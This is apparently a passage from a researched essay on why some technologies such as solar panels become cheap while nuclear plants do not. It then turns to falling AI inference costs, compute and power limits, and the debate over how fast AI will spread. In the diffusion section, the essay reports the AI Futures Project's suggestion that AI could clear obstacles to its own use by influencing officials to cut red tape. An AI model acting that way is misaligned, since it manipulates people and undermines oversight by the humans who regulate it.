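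*Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with David Roberts, describes complexity as depending on both the number of parts and how tightly they affect each other. Schmidt tests for this by asking what else has to change if an engineer upgrades one component. A phone will accept a bigger battery of the same voltage with no other changes. A wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless engineers redesign the rest of it. In a nuclear plant, engineers discover many of these interactions only after construction, and they may wait years for the next chance to apply what they learned.

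Some technologies need more customisation than others. A solar panel in India looks much like one in Switzerland, but a biomass plant has to suit the local fuel, and insulation for an old house has to suit the house. On this account, solar panels became cheap because they are simple and standard, while nuclear plants stayed expensive because they are complex and each has to be adapted to its site.

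Schmidt adds a refinement from later work with Malhotra, unpublished at the time of the interview. A simple product seems to need a fairly complicated manufacturing process for its cost to fall far. A stone axe takes about five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, while a solar module takes hundreds. The history of solar panels fits this idea well, since much of the saving came from thinner wafers, better equipment and larger factories.

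The two properties also fit cases that Malhotra and Schmidt did not consider. Boeing could not make its supersonic airliner quieter without a new engine, a new wing and much more weight, which is the kind of interaction they describe. Electric motors were simple and standard, but each factory needed its own layout. Waymo can copy its software for almost nothing but has to map and test in each new city. Customisation therefore seems to explain slow diffusion at least as well as it explains high cost.

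However, a scheme like this is easy to fit in hindsight, because whoever classifies a technology already knows whether it became cheap. Malhotra and Schmidt themselves call for more systematic ways of measuring both properties. A technology's category can also change. Early wind turbines varied with local conditions, but manufacturers later settled on standard platforms, so a forecaster who classified turbines too early would have put them in the wrong category.

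### What construction budgets show

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected data on how far they exceed their budgets. Lin, in *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*, gives these averages:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University published a newer comparison in 2025. According to Boston University, it covers 662 energy projects of ten types, built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. Power Magazine reports that the average project cost 40.6% more than planned. Total spending was $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, an excess of 67%, so the most expensive projects must have had larger percentage overruns than the average project. Nuclear plants exceeded their budgets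 by 102.5% on average, according to a statement carried by the University of Chicago (2025), while solar plants and transmission lines had the best records.

An overrun measures how far a project exceeded its budget, so a technology can be expensive, or become more expensive over time, without overruns. The figures also cover only completed projects, which leaves out abandoned ones like the VC Summer reactors. Still, they are a fair test of whether people can predict what a technology will cost, and the ranking matches the one for learning rates.

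Studies of energy projects also help to separate size from the other explanations. The study by Sovacool and Ryu found that projects above 1,561 megawatts were particularly expensive to complete, according to Air Quality News. But an older study by Sovacool and colleagues, described in Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, found that nuclear plants exceeded their budgets whatever their size, and that bigger projects did worse only among dams. Wilson and colleagues, using data on 350 electricity projects, found that larger nuclear plants carried more risk, while larger solar and wind projects had smaller overruns. A big solar farm consists of many copies of the same small unit, so the size of the unit seems to matter more than the size of the project.

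Software is a useful check because it has no physical size. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a newer study that Flyvbjerg co-wrote, in which only about 41% of 5,360 IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants. But 18% of the IT projects went over by more than half, and those cost on average 453% more than planned. The study itself suggests that building each system to order is one cause of these extreme cases and that standard modules would help, though its data can't prove any of the explanations it considers. If this is right, customisation can cause extreme cost overruns even when nothing physically large is being built.

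### How far cost forecasts miss

A forecaster who ignores the causes and just extends the past trend does surprisingly well, within wide limits. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on price and cost records for many products. Their model says that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

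Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock. Shocks are permanent in this model, so a bad year moves costs onto a higher path, and they don't tend to return to the old one.

They then pretended to be at many different dates in the past. At each one they estimated μ from the previous five years and forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

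τ + τ²/m

where τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks piling up, and the second from having estimated the trend wrongly. With five years of data, a ten-year forecast should have a typical error five times as large as a one-year forecast. The actual errors grew at about this rate, but were larger than the simple version predicts, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for that. At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted.

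They also forecast future prices for solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. Putting their values into the corrected formula gives a median of about 25 cents for 2025, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.23. The actual price at the end of 2025 was 9 cents, near the bottom of the range but inside it, even after adjusting for inflation. The forecast passed partly because the top of the range was about 25 times the bottom. Solar power also has decades of data and a fairly steady trend, so a forecast for a technology with a shorter record should be even less certain.

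*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from experience curves, which use production instead of years, were only slightly more accurate than forecasts from time trends, and that the two usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. The solar figures suggest that this is because steady growth in production makes the two curves almost the same.

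### The search for a base rate

When Linch asked how often technologies fail to scale, the only number anyone offered was Denkenberger's, that 2–10% of patents earn enough money to be worth maintaining. Denkenberger linked to a web page for this range but named no study. The figure also conflates whether an invention makes money with whether its owner pays to keep the patent in force. A company may keep paying for a patent that earns nothing in order to block a competitor.

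Even if the figure is accurate, it does not measure what Linch asked about. A patent covers one invention, often a small improvement, and a single technology may involve thousands. If a technology that succeeds everywhere has 1,000 patents and 50 of them earn back their fees, the success rate is 5% by patent and 100% by technology. As Denkenberger pointed out, an inventor doesn't need a working prototype to get a patent, so the figure also includes ideas that nobody ever made work. Few patented inventions would change the world, however cheap they were. Denkenberger acknowledged this too but still thought patents a useful reference class. They are useful for deciding whether to file a patent, but not for answering Linch's question.

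Other reference classes give completely different answers:

| Reference class | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, on Denkenberger's figure | Earns enough to be worth maintaining | 2–10% |
| 45 energy technologies critical to climate targets, as of 2019 | Already good and cheap enough | 16% |
| The six cases compared above | Cheap and common by 2026 | 33% |
| 66 products with cost records | Cost fell significantly over time | 80% |
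| 41 energy technologies with published learning rates | Cost fell with experience | 98% |

Wilson and colleagues took the 45 technologies from the International Energy Agency and report that 38 of them still needed to improve substantially in cost and performance. Most of those 38 are unfinished rather than failed, and some will scale.

The 80% figure comes from Farmer and Lafond, who started with 66 products and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear electricity, but also crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar, which are not new technologies. Nearly two-thirds of the 66 are industrial chemicals and metals. Reducing a product's cost is also a much weaker achievement than making it cheap, which took half a century of falling costs for solar panels.

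The main problem with the two highest figures is how products got onto the lists. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost records were available, and a product has a cost record only if somebody made and sold it for years. A learning rate requires even more, since Sweerts and colleagues say that production should have doubled several times before anyone calculates one. Cultured meat could not appear on either list, and neither could gold made in an accelerator. The effect of this kind of selection is easy to write down:

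observed odds of success = true odds × (chance that a success gets onto the list ÷ chance that a failure does)

Costs fell for 53 of the 66 products and did not fall for the other 13, so the observed odds of success are about 4 to 1. Products whose costs fell may be more likely to leave a record, but nobody has measured how much more likely. If they were five times as likely as the others, the true success rate would be about 45%. If they were twenty times as likely, it would be about 17%.

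Lists of famous failures have the opposite bias. Linch also hoped for statistics, but most of the replies offered individual examples, which can't show how common failure is, however many there are. The failures that come to mind are also unusual. Concorde is famous because it flew passengers for 27 years, much further than most failed technologies get. The six cases here deliberately mix failures and successes, so the 33% mostly reflects how they were chosen.

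The success rate also depends on when the count is made. In 2002, solar panels were a novelty, driverless cars were research vehicles and nobody had made a cultured burger. Of the five technologies that existed then, only electric motors had clearly become cheap and common, a success rate of 20%. By 2026 it was two out of six, or three if driverless taxis are counted early. Someone counting in 1899 would have classed electric factories as a failure.

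A better study would take the technologies that specialists in, say, 1970 had seen working and expected to become cheap, and check what happened to all of them, including those now forgotten. Without a count like that, the base rate for Linch's question is unknown, and it could plausibly be well below or well above half. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that if a product has been on sale for a decade or more and its cost has been falling, the cost will probably keep falling. The high success rates in the table do not apply to technologies that have only been demonstrated.

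### Restraint by choice

Some technologies stay rare because people decide not to use them, a cause that Linch set aside.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has studied technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue and that people held back from anyway. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises three case studies by a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger:

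- **Geoengineering**, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1–10 billion a year. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research, and small advocacy groups have stopped field experiments.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one took place only after several vaccines had won approval in the usual way. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials for various diseases between 1970 and 2018.
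- **Nuclear power**, which Italy banned and other countries restricted through expensive safety rules.

Korzekwa thinks social norms were a large part of why these technologies were held back, especially where regulations backed up the norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked far more than a fine. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for refusing something that would have gone well.

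Norms can also loosen quickly. Korzekwa credits the editor of a major climate journal with breaking the taboo on geoengineering research, after which the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The main doubt about these cases, which Korzekwa himself raises, is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. The benefits of cheap nuclear power or an earlier vaccine would have gone mostly to the public, so companies had little reason to fight for them. Restraint in such cases is weaker evidence that society can resist a technology its owner would profit from. The geoengineering figures are also estimates for something nobody has tried at scale, and early cost estimates for Concorde were about five times too low.

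Challenge trials are the clearest example of restraint, because researchers already know how to run them and cost was not the obstacle. Supersonic airliners and cultured meat are the weakest examples, because they would still be too expensive for most buyers if every ban were lifted. Nuclear power is in between. Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in American construction costs to safety oversight, which is more than the containment study by Eash-Gates and colleagues supports.

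Restraint and high cost are hard to separate, partly because restraint raises costs. When a country stops building something, its firms stop learning how to build it cheaply, and after thirty years the technology looks as if it had always been too expensive. Korzekwa thinks this happened to nuclear power after 1970. It probably did to some extent, since few of the workers at Vogtle had built a reactor before. But lost experience can't fully explain the high cost, because American costs also rose while utilities were building the most reactors.

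The three studies can't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts chose cases that involved restraint. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a longer list, which includes human cloning, biological weapons and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, though it notes that most technologies never face a ban. It also warns that countries can evade bans, as the Soviet Union did when it signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them. Most of the pauses on the list have lasted about fifty years.

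According to the same essay, the US Atomic Energy Commission expected in 1973 that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%. The forecasters had already lowered their estimate once, and they could not have learned from reactor physics that it was still too high.

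## The cost of running AI in large quantities

Without a reliable base rate, a forecaster has to judge the cost of AI from its own record, which is short but unusually detailed. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Its owner can copy it for almost nothing, as Waymo can copy its driving software, but every copy needs chips and electricity whenever somebody uses it. Language models write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and for each new token the chips have to work through much of the file again. The cost of a task is therefore

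cost per task = F/N + n·c

The average cost of a task is F/N + nc, where F is the cost of training the model, N is the number of tasks it ever does, n is the number of tokens per task, and c is the cost of the chips and power for one token. With heavy use, F/N becomes negligible. But nc does not shrink with use, because the millionth task needs as much chip time as the first. It falls only if chips improve, software uses them better, or a smaller model or fewer tokens can do the same job.

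### What happened to one expensive result

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports December 2024 results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. With six attempts at each puzzle, it solved 75.7% of them and cost $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 87.5%, but used about 57 million tokens and cost $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

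In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, which ARC Prize verified. A person costs about ten times as much per puzzle, and the more expensive o3 run cost about 8,800 times as much.

The ratio of 8,800 exaggerates the progress. Nobody paid $4,560, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, as ARC Prize later reported. The figure applies the price of a related product, o3-pro, to the tokens that the preview used. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize first estimated the cost at about $3,000 and later at possibly $30,000. The estimates used the same token count and differed only in the assumed price. Making 1,024 attempts was also a very wasteful way to gain 12 percentage points.

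Comparing costs at similar scores is fairer. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.493 a puzzle in November 2025. The o3 preview had cost about 53 times as much per puzzle for a similar score eleven months earlier. Some of the gain may be specific to these puzzles. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice set, and later developers had more time to prepare for the same kind of test. Even so, the drop was fast compared with that of solar panels, which took more than 25 years after 1976 to become 50 times cheaper.

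### Why a puzzle is not a job

Unlike most paid work, a puzzle has one right answer, contains everything needed to find it, and costs nothing to mark. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro came top of an index of ten benchmarks but scored only 40% on GDPval-AA, which uses tasks modelled on professional work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57%, and GLM-5, which is free to download, scored 45%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarises a harder test from November 2026 in *Our latest work*. It gave six models real tasks from its own office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

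Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the costs of AI and human labour using tasks timed by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Redwood found that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of that length, and that this percentage has not risen as the tasks have got longer. This suggests that AI bills are growing because models take on longer tasks.

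But half of the attempts fail, so someone has to check them all. Suppose that checking an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, and that each new attempt also succeeds half the time. Each success then costs (3% + 20%)/0.5, or 46% of the human cost, and the model accounts for only 6 percentage points of that. If the model were free, the total would still be 40%. For work like this, better reliability would save far more than cheaper tokens.

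Gartner, a consultancy, is more pessimistic than Redwood. It warned in June 2026 that AI coding agents were becoming more expensive than the developers they replace, according to Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026), a daily news digest. The digest gives no figures, so Redwood's estimate is the better evidence, although it comes from test tasks rather than company accounts.

### How fast prices are falling

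According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the price of a million input tokens fell from $60 for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a 600-fold drop, or about fourfold a year. GPT-3 was a flagship model and Gemini 2.0 Flash is an economy one, but Flash beats even GPT-4, which cost $30, on most benchmarks. Epoch AI found that prices for a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

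Those are mostly prices per token, and newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore worked out the whole bill for running a benchmark, by multiplying the tokens that each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a model of unchanging ability. They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score, since a careful buyer would not choose it.

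Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for science and 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. The estimate for repairs to real software, the benchmark closest to paid work, is a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes a price rise.

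Gundlach and colleagues also estimated where the savings came from. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near cost. They took the slower fall in the price of open models as the technical part and attributed the rest to shrinking profit margins. They then divided by the improvement in hardware, whose cost for a given performance drops about 30% a year. For the science questions this gives

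5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

Margins can't shrink forever, as solar panel makers discovered when they sold below cost. Most of the future decline in the price of running AI therefore has to come from better algorithms, and nobody has a theory of how long algorithms will keep improving.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible, because if tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best result costs 10 times as much. However, the upward trend is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and such models are not always expensive to run. When Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead in early 2026, running it through the whole index cost $892, compared with $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6.

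Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, thinks the high cost of new capabilities may persist. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord argues that this extends a model's abilities largely by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs, which cost more each time the model is used. In a reply, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, but says that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since o3.

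The latest estimates of how fast prices are falling differ widely, even for capabilities that are no longer new. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance on a task. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token for a given capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability and matched it to 21,024 posted prices. Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the scale gave central estimates between 29% and 59%.

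Developers seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale, and prices tracked model by model fell only 7% a year. The savings come when a new model does more for a similar price, and half of the fall in Zhu's index came in just two months, February and September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Part of the gap between Zhu and Epoch comes from which models they count. Zhu's main index gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with records of use in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year when the models were weighted equally and about 21-fold when Zhu weighted them by use. Buyers who switch to new models quickly may therefore have seen prices fall at roughly Epoch's rate. But switching can't explain the whole gap, because the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability in Zhu's data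 fell only 37% to 57% a year. Epoch's estimate also goes back to 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

The trend in the price of a completed task is harder to establish because it depends on how many tokens each model used in each month. Zhu had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to earlier months. The main estimate ranges from a fall of 77% a year to a rise of 86%. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. Zhu also notes that the data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's figure, too few to test that figure.

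Together, the studies make it very likely that a capability gets cheaper after it first appears. They don't establish whether the cost of a typical paid task falls by closer to 50% or 90% a year.

### Chips, buildings and power

Computing power can run short even when prices are low. Total capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. But in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Developers had already begun to complain about usage limits, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

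Chips, like solar panels, are small, and factories make them in large numbers. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. Its measure of agent capacity also counts memory and the links between chips, because a chip is idle much of the time if it can calculate faster than its memory can supply the model's numbers.

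The factories that make the chips are large and slow to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Memory was also in short supply. In June, Best Practice AI reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were preparing very large investments in memory production, and that Apple had raised the prices of its laptops and tablets by 20%. Micron, another memory maker, reported a 15-fold rise in profit. Shortages this profitable tend to attract new factories, as the shortage of solar-grade silicon did after 2006, but the new supply takes years to arrive.

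Data centres, like power plants, are large projects built on site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, so most of the money goes on factory-made equipment. In that respect a data centre is more like a solar farm than a nuclear plant, so its costs seem less likely to run out of control.

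Electricity is a small part of the cost. Spread over five years without interest, the $38 billion comes to $7.6 billion a year. At $82 a megawatt-hour, the top of IRENA's range for round-the-clock solar power, the electricity to run the data centre at a full gigawatt all year would cost about $720 million. Doubling that price would raise the data centre's yearly cost by less than a tenth.

Getting the electricity at all is the harder problem. In June 2026, emergency capacity warnings were issued for the American grid as demand from data centres grew, according to Best Practice AI. That month OpenAI and Broadcom also unveiled chip designs that would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about nine reactors like the long-delayed ones at Vogtle. Data centre owners can install gas turbines or batteries instead of waiting for the grid, and would pay a lot for them, since an idle data centre leaves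 billions of dollars' worth of chips unused.

Investors have so far covered the rising cost of AI. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In August Epoch concluded from Anthropic's plans that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, warned that spending by the cloud companies resembles the dotcom bubble, according to Best Practice AI.

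### Limits on capability and limits on quantity

These shortages affect the growth of training runs differently from the number of copies in use. A large training run needs a huge number of chips working together for months, which is easiest at one enormous site. Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, and its owner can run it wherever there is room.

| Constraint | Effect on training scale-up | Effect on the number of copies |
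|---|---|---|
| **Chip output** | Strong, since one run needs so many at once | Strong, since every copy needs some |
| **Memory output** | Moderate | Strong, since memory often limits how fast a copy can write |
| **Size of the largest data centre** | Strong, unless developers train across several sites | Weak |
| **Grid connections** | Strong at the largest sites | Moderate, since smaller sites can share the load |
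| **Capital** | Strong, since developers pay before they have a product | Weaker, since customers pay as they use it |

The size of the largest site is already a constraint. Epoch expects no data centre to have much more capacity than SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee until the second half of 2027, according to posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expects growth in the largest site's capacity to return to its earlier trend by early 2028. Until then, training runs that depend on a single site may grow more slowly, while the total number of chips, and so the number of AI copies that can run, keeps rising.

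Training and running models also require the same chips. A developer short of capacity must choose between training a bigger model and serving more customers. The bigger model may then cost more to serve, so AI can be abundant at one level of capability and scarce at the level just above it. Suppose a firm's computing budget quadruples in a year, as Anthropic's has been doing. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the firm can run 20 to 40 times as many copies at last year's level. If it uses the best model available, whose cost rises 3- to 18-fold, it can run at most a third more copies than last year, and perhaps only a quarter as many.

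### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends in computing, investment, hardware and energy to the end of the decade. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the data centres under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for all the agents.

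Not all of these trends can last until 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, faster than the 3.3-fold growth in total chip capacity. If both rates continued for four years, the largest run would use five times as large a share of the world's AI chips as it does now, unless developers trained for longer instead. Spending will hit a limit sooner. Anthropic is spending on computing at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, and if that continued to quadruple every year for four more years, it would reach $10 trillion, about a third of American GDP. Growth in training therefore seems likely to slow before 2030, even if nothing goes wrong.

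The price of existing capabilities could keep falling after that. Suppose a task costs $100 at the end of 2026. If its price fell 5.3-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions, it would cost about 13 cents four years later. At Zhu's rate of 40% a year, it would cost $13, though that rate is for tokens and may not apply to whole tasks. If hardware kept improving but algorithms didn't, it would cost $24. Unlike cultured meat, AI has no known cost floor near today's prices.

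A collapse in investment would hurt the training of new AI models more than the use of existing ones. Developers would have to cancel their largest projects, but the chips already installed would still work, and owners who had written off what they paid for them could rent them out cheaply. The number of AI copies running could keep growing for a while, until the chips wore out and nobody replaced them.

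## How fast AI is spreading and what history says about its pace

Even cheap AI would change little if few people used it. American factories took more than thirty years to gain much from electric motors, and some forecasters expect AI to take about as long. Others think it will spread within a few years, because anyone with a phone can use it and because it may help people install it.

### The case for decades

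In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects over several decades. They think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so they would expect its effects to come slowly even if the models kept improving quickly.

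Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| **Products** | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning a capability into something reliable |
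| **Early adoption** | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it; safety |
| **Adaptation** | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

An AI company controls the first stage and much of the second. After that it depends on other people, who have to find out what the product is good for and then rearrange their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already sped up much of what is easy to speed up, and regulation or other outside constraints tend to hold back the parts that are still slow.

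Much of their evidence comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

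The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, replies that these examples describe the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. (The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years.) A hospital that wants a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract and training sessions, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

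Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Even if the higher one is right, asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan is a much smaller change than letting it choose the treatment. The argument about aggressive users seems right for software companies, where a slow firm can lose its customers to a fast one. It is weaker for hospitals and courts, where an aggressive user still needs other people's permission.

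Brooks gets to decades by generalising from technologies he has watched. He separates four time scales:

- **Research:** an idea takes 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration.
- **Hype:** public excitement can build in months. In mid-2025 no buses in San Francisco advertised AI agents, and soon nearly all the AI advertisements on them did.
- **Deployment at scale:** software typically takes 20 years or more, and hardware longer.
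- **Reshaping the economy:** this takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale.

Brooks's example for software is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began it in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks answered that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about all his other examples.

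Brooks's 50-year rule doesn't fit all the cases. American factories began adopting electric motors rapidly about 35 years after the first reliable ones went on sale. Linux had to compete with operating systems that already did a similar job, so its slow rise is weak evidence of how fast a product with no close substitute will spread. Fifty years looks more like the slow end of the range than a fixed rule. Brooks's predictions have held up better for hardware, where driverless cars have so far followed his schedule.

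### The case for speed

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic reasons to expect AI to spread quickly. AI runs on computers and networks that people already have, and a new user only needs to type or speak. Electricity, by contrast, took over 30 years to get from American cities to farm households.

Workers can also start using AI without waiting for their employer to adopt it, which factory workers could not do with electric motors. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks.

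AI may also remove some of the obstacles to its own use. Appel and colleagues, crediting the economist Anton Korinek, note that skilled workers have usually had to figure out how to apply a new technology, and that AI might now do some of this itself. If so, it could supply the kind of expertise that was scarce when factories were switching to motors. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be the first heavy users, since they face little regulation and know the technology best. They would use AI to speed up AI research, and the resulting systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

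Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Usage rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The episode supports both sides, because a useful capability went largely unused for almost a year, but a product change then removed the obstacle almost at once.

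A product update can't remove every obstacle to adoption. Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks require a lot of background information about the business, which some firms would have to spend heavily to collect and modernise. OpenAI has also been sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models, much as Detroit Edison did with motors in 1905. OpenAI would have little reason to send engineers if its models could already do this work alone.

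The two camps disagree most about whether AI can improve itself. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, *AI 2027* has superhuman AI emerging from a relatively isolated laboratory, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on feedback from real use. They point out that self-driving took two decades because developers could not safely release unfinished cars to learn on the road. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from inefficient learning and better AI need not repeat it. That is a good reply about learning, but cars that learned quickly would still need permits, depots and passengers who trusted them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

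### How many people use AI

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and enthusiasts often chart this beside the slower growth of Netflix, Spotify and Facebook. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chart is misleading. Netflix required a subscription, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Facebook is of little use until a person's friends have joined. ChatGPT also seems to have taken about another year to reach 200 million users. Two months was long enough for curious people to try it, but not for many of them to change how they work.

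Surveys of workers are more informative. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares AI with earlier technologies by measuring time from each one's first usable product.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Share of American workers using it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| **Generative AI** | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% in mid-2024, 45% in spring 2026 |
| **Internet** | Commercial opening, 1995 | 16% in 1997, 26% in 2000, 42% in 2001 |
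| **Computers** | First mass-market PCs, 1977 | 25% in 1984, 37% in 1989, 46% in 1993 |

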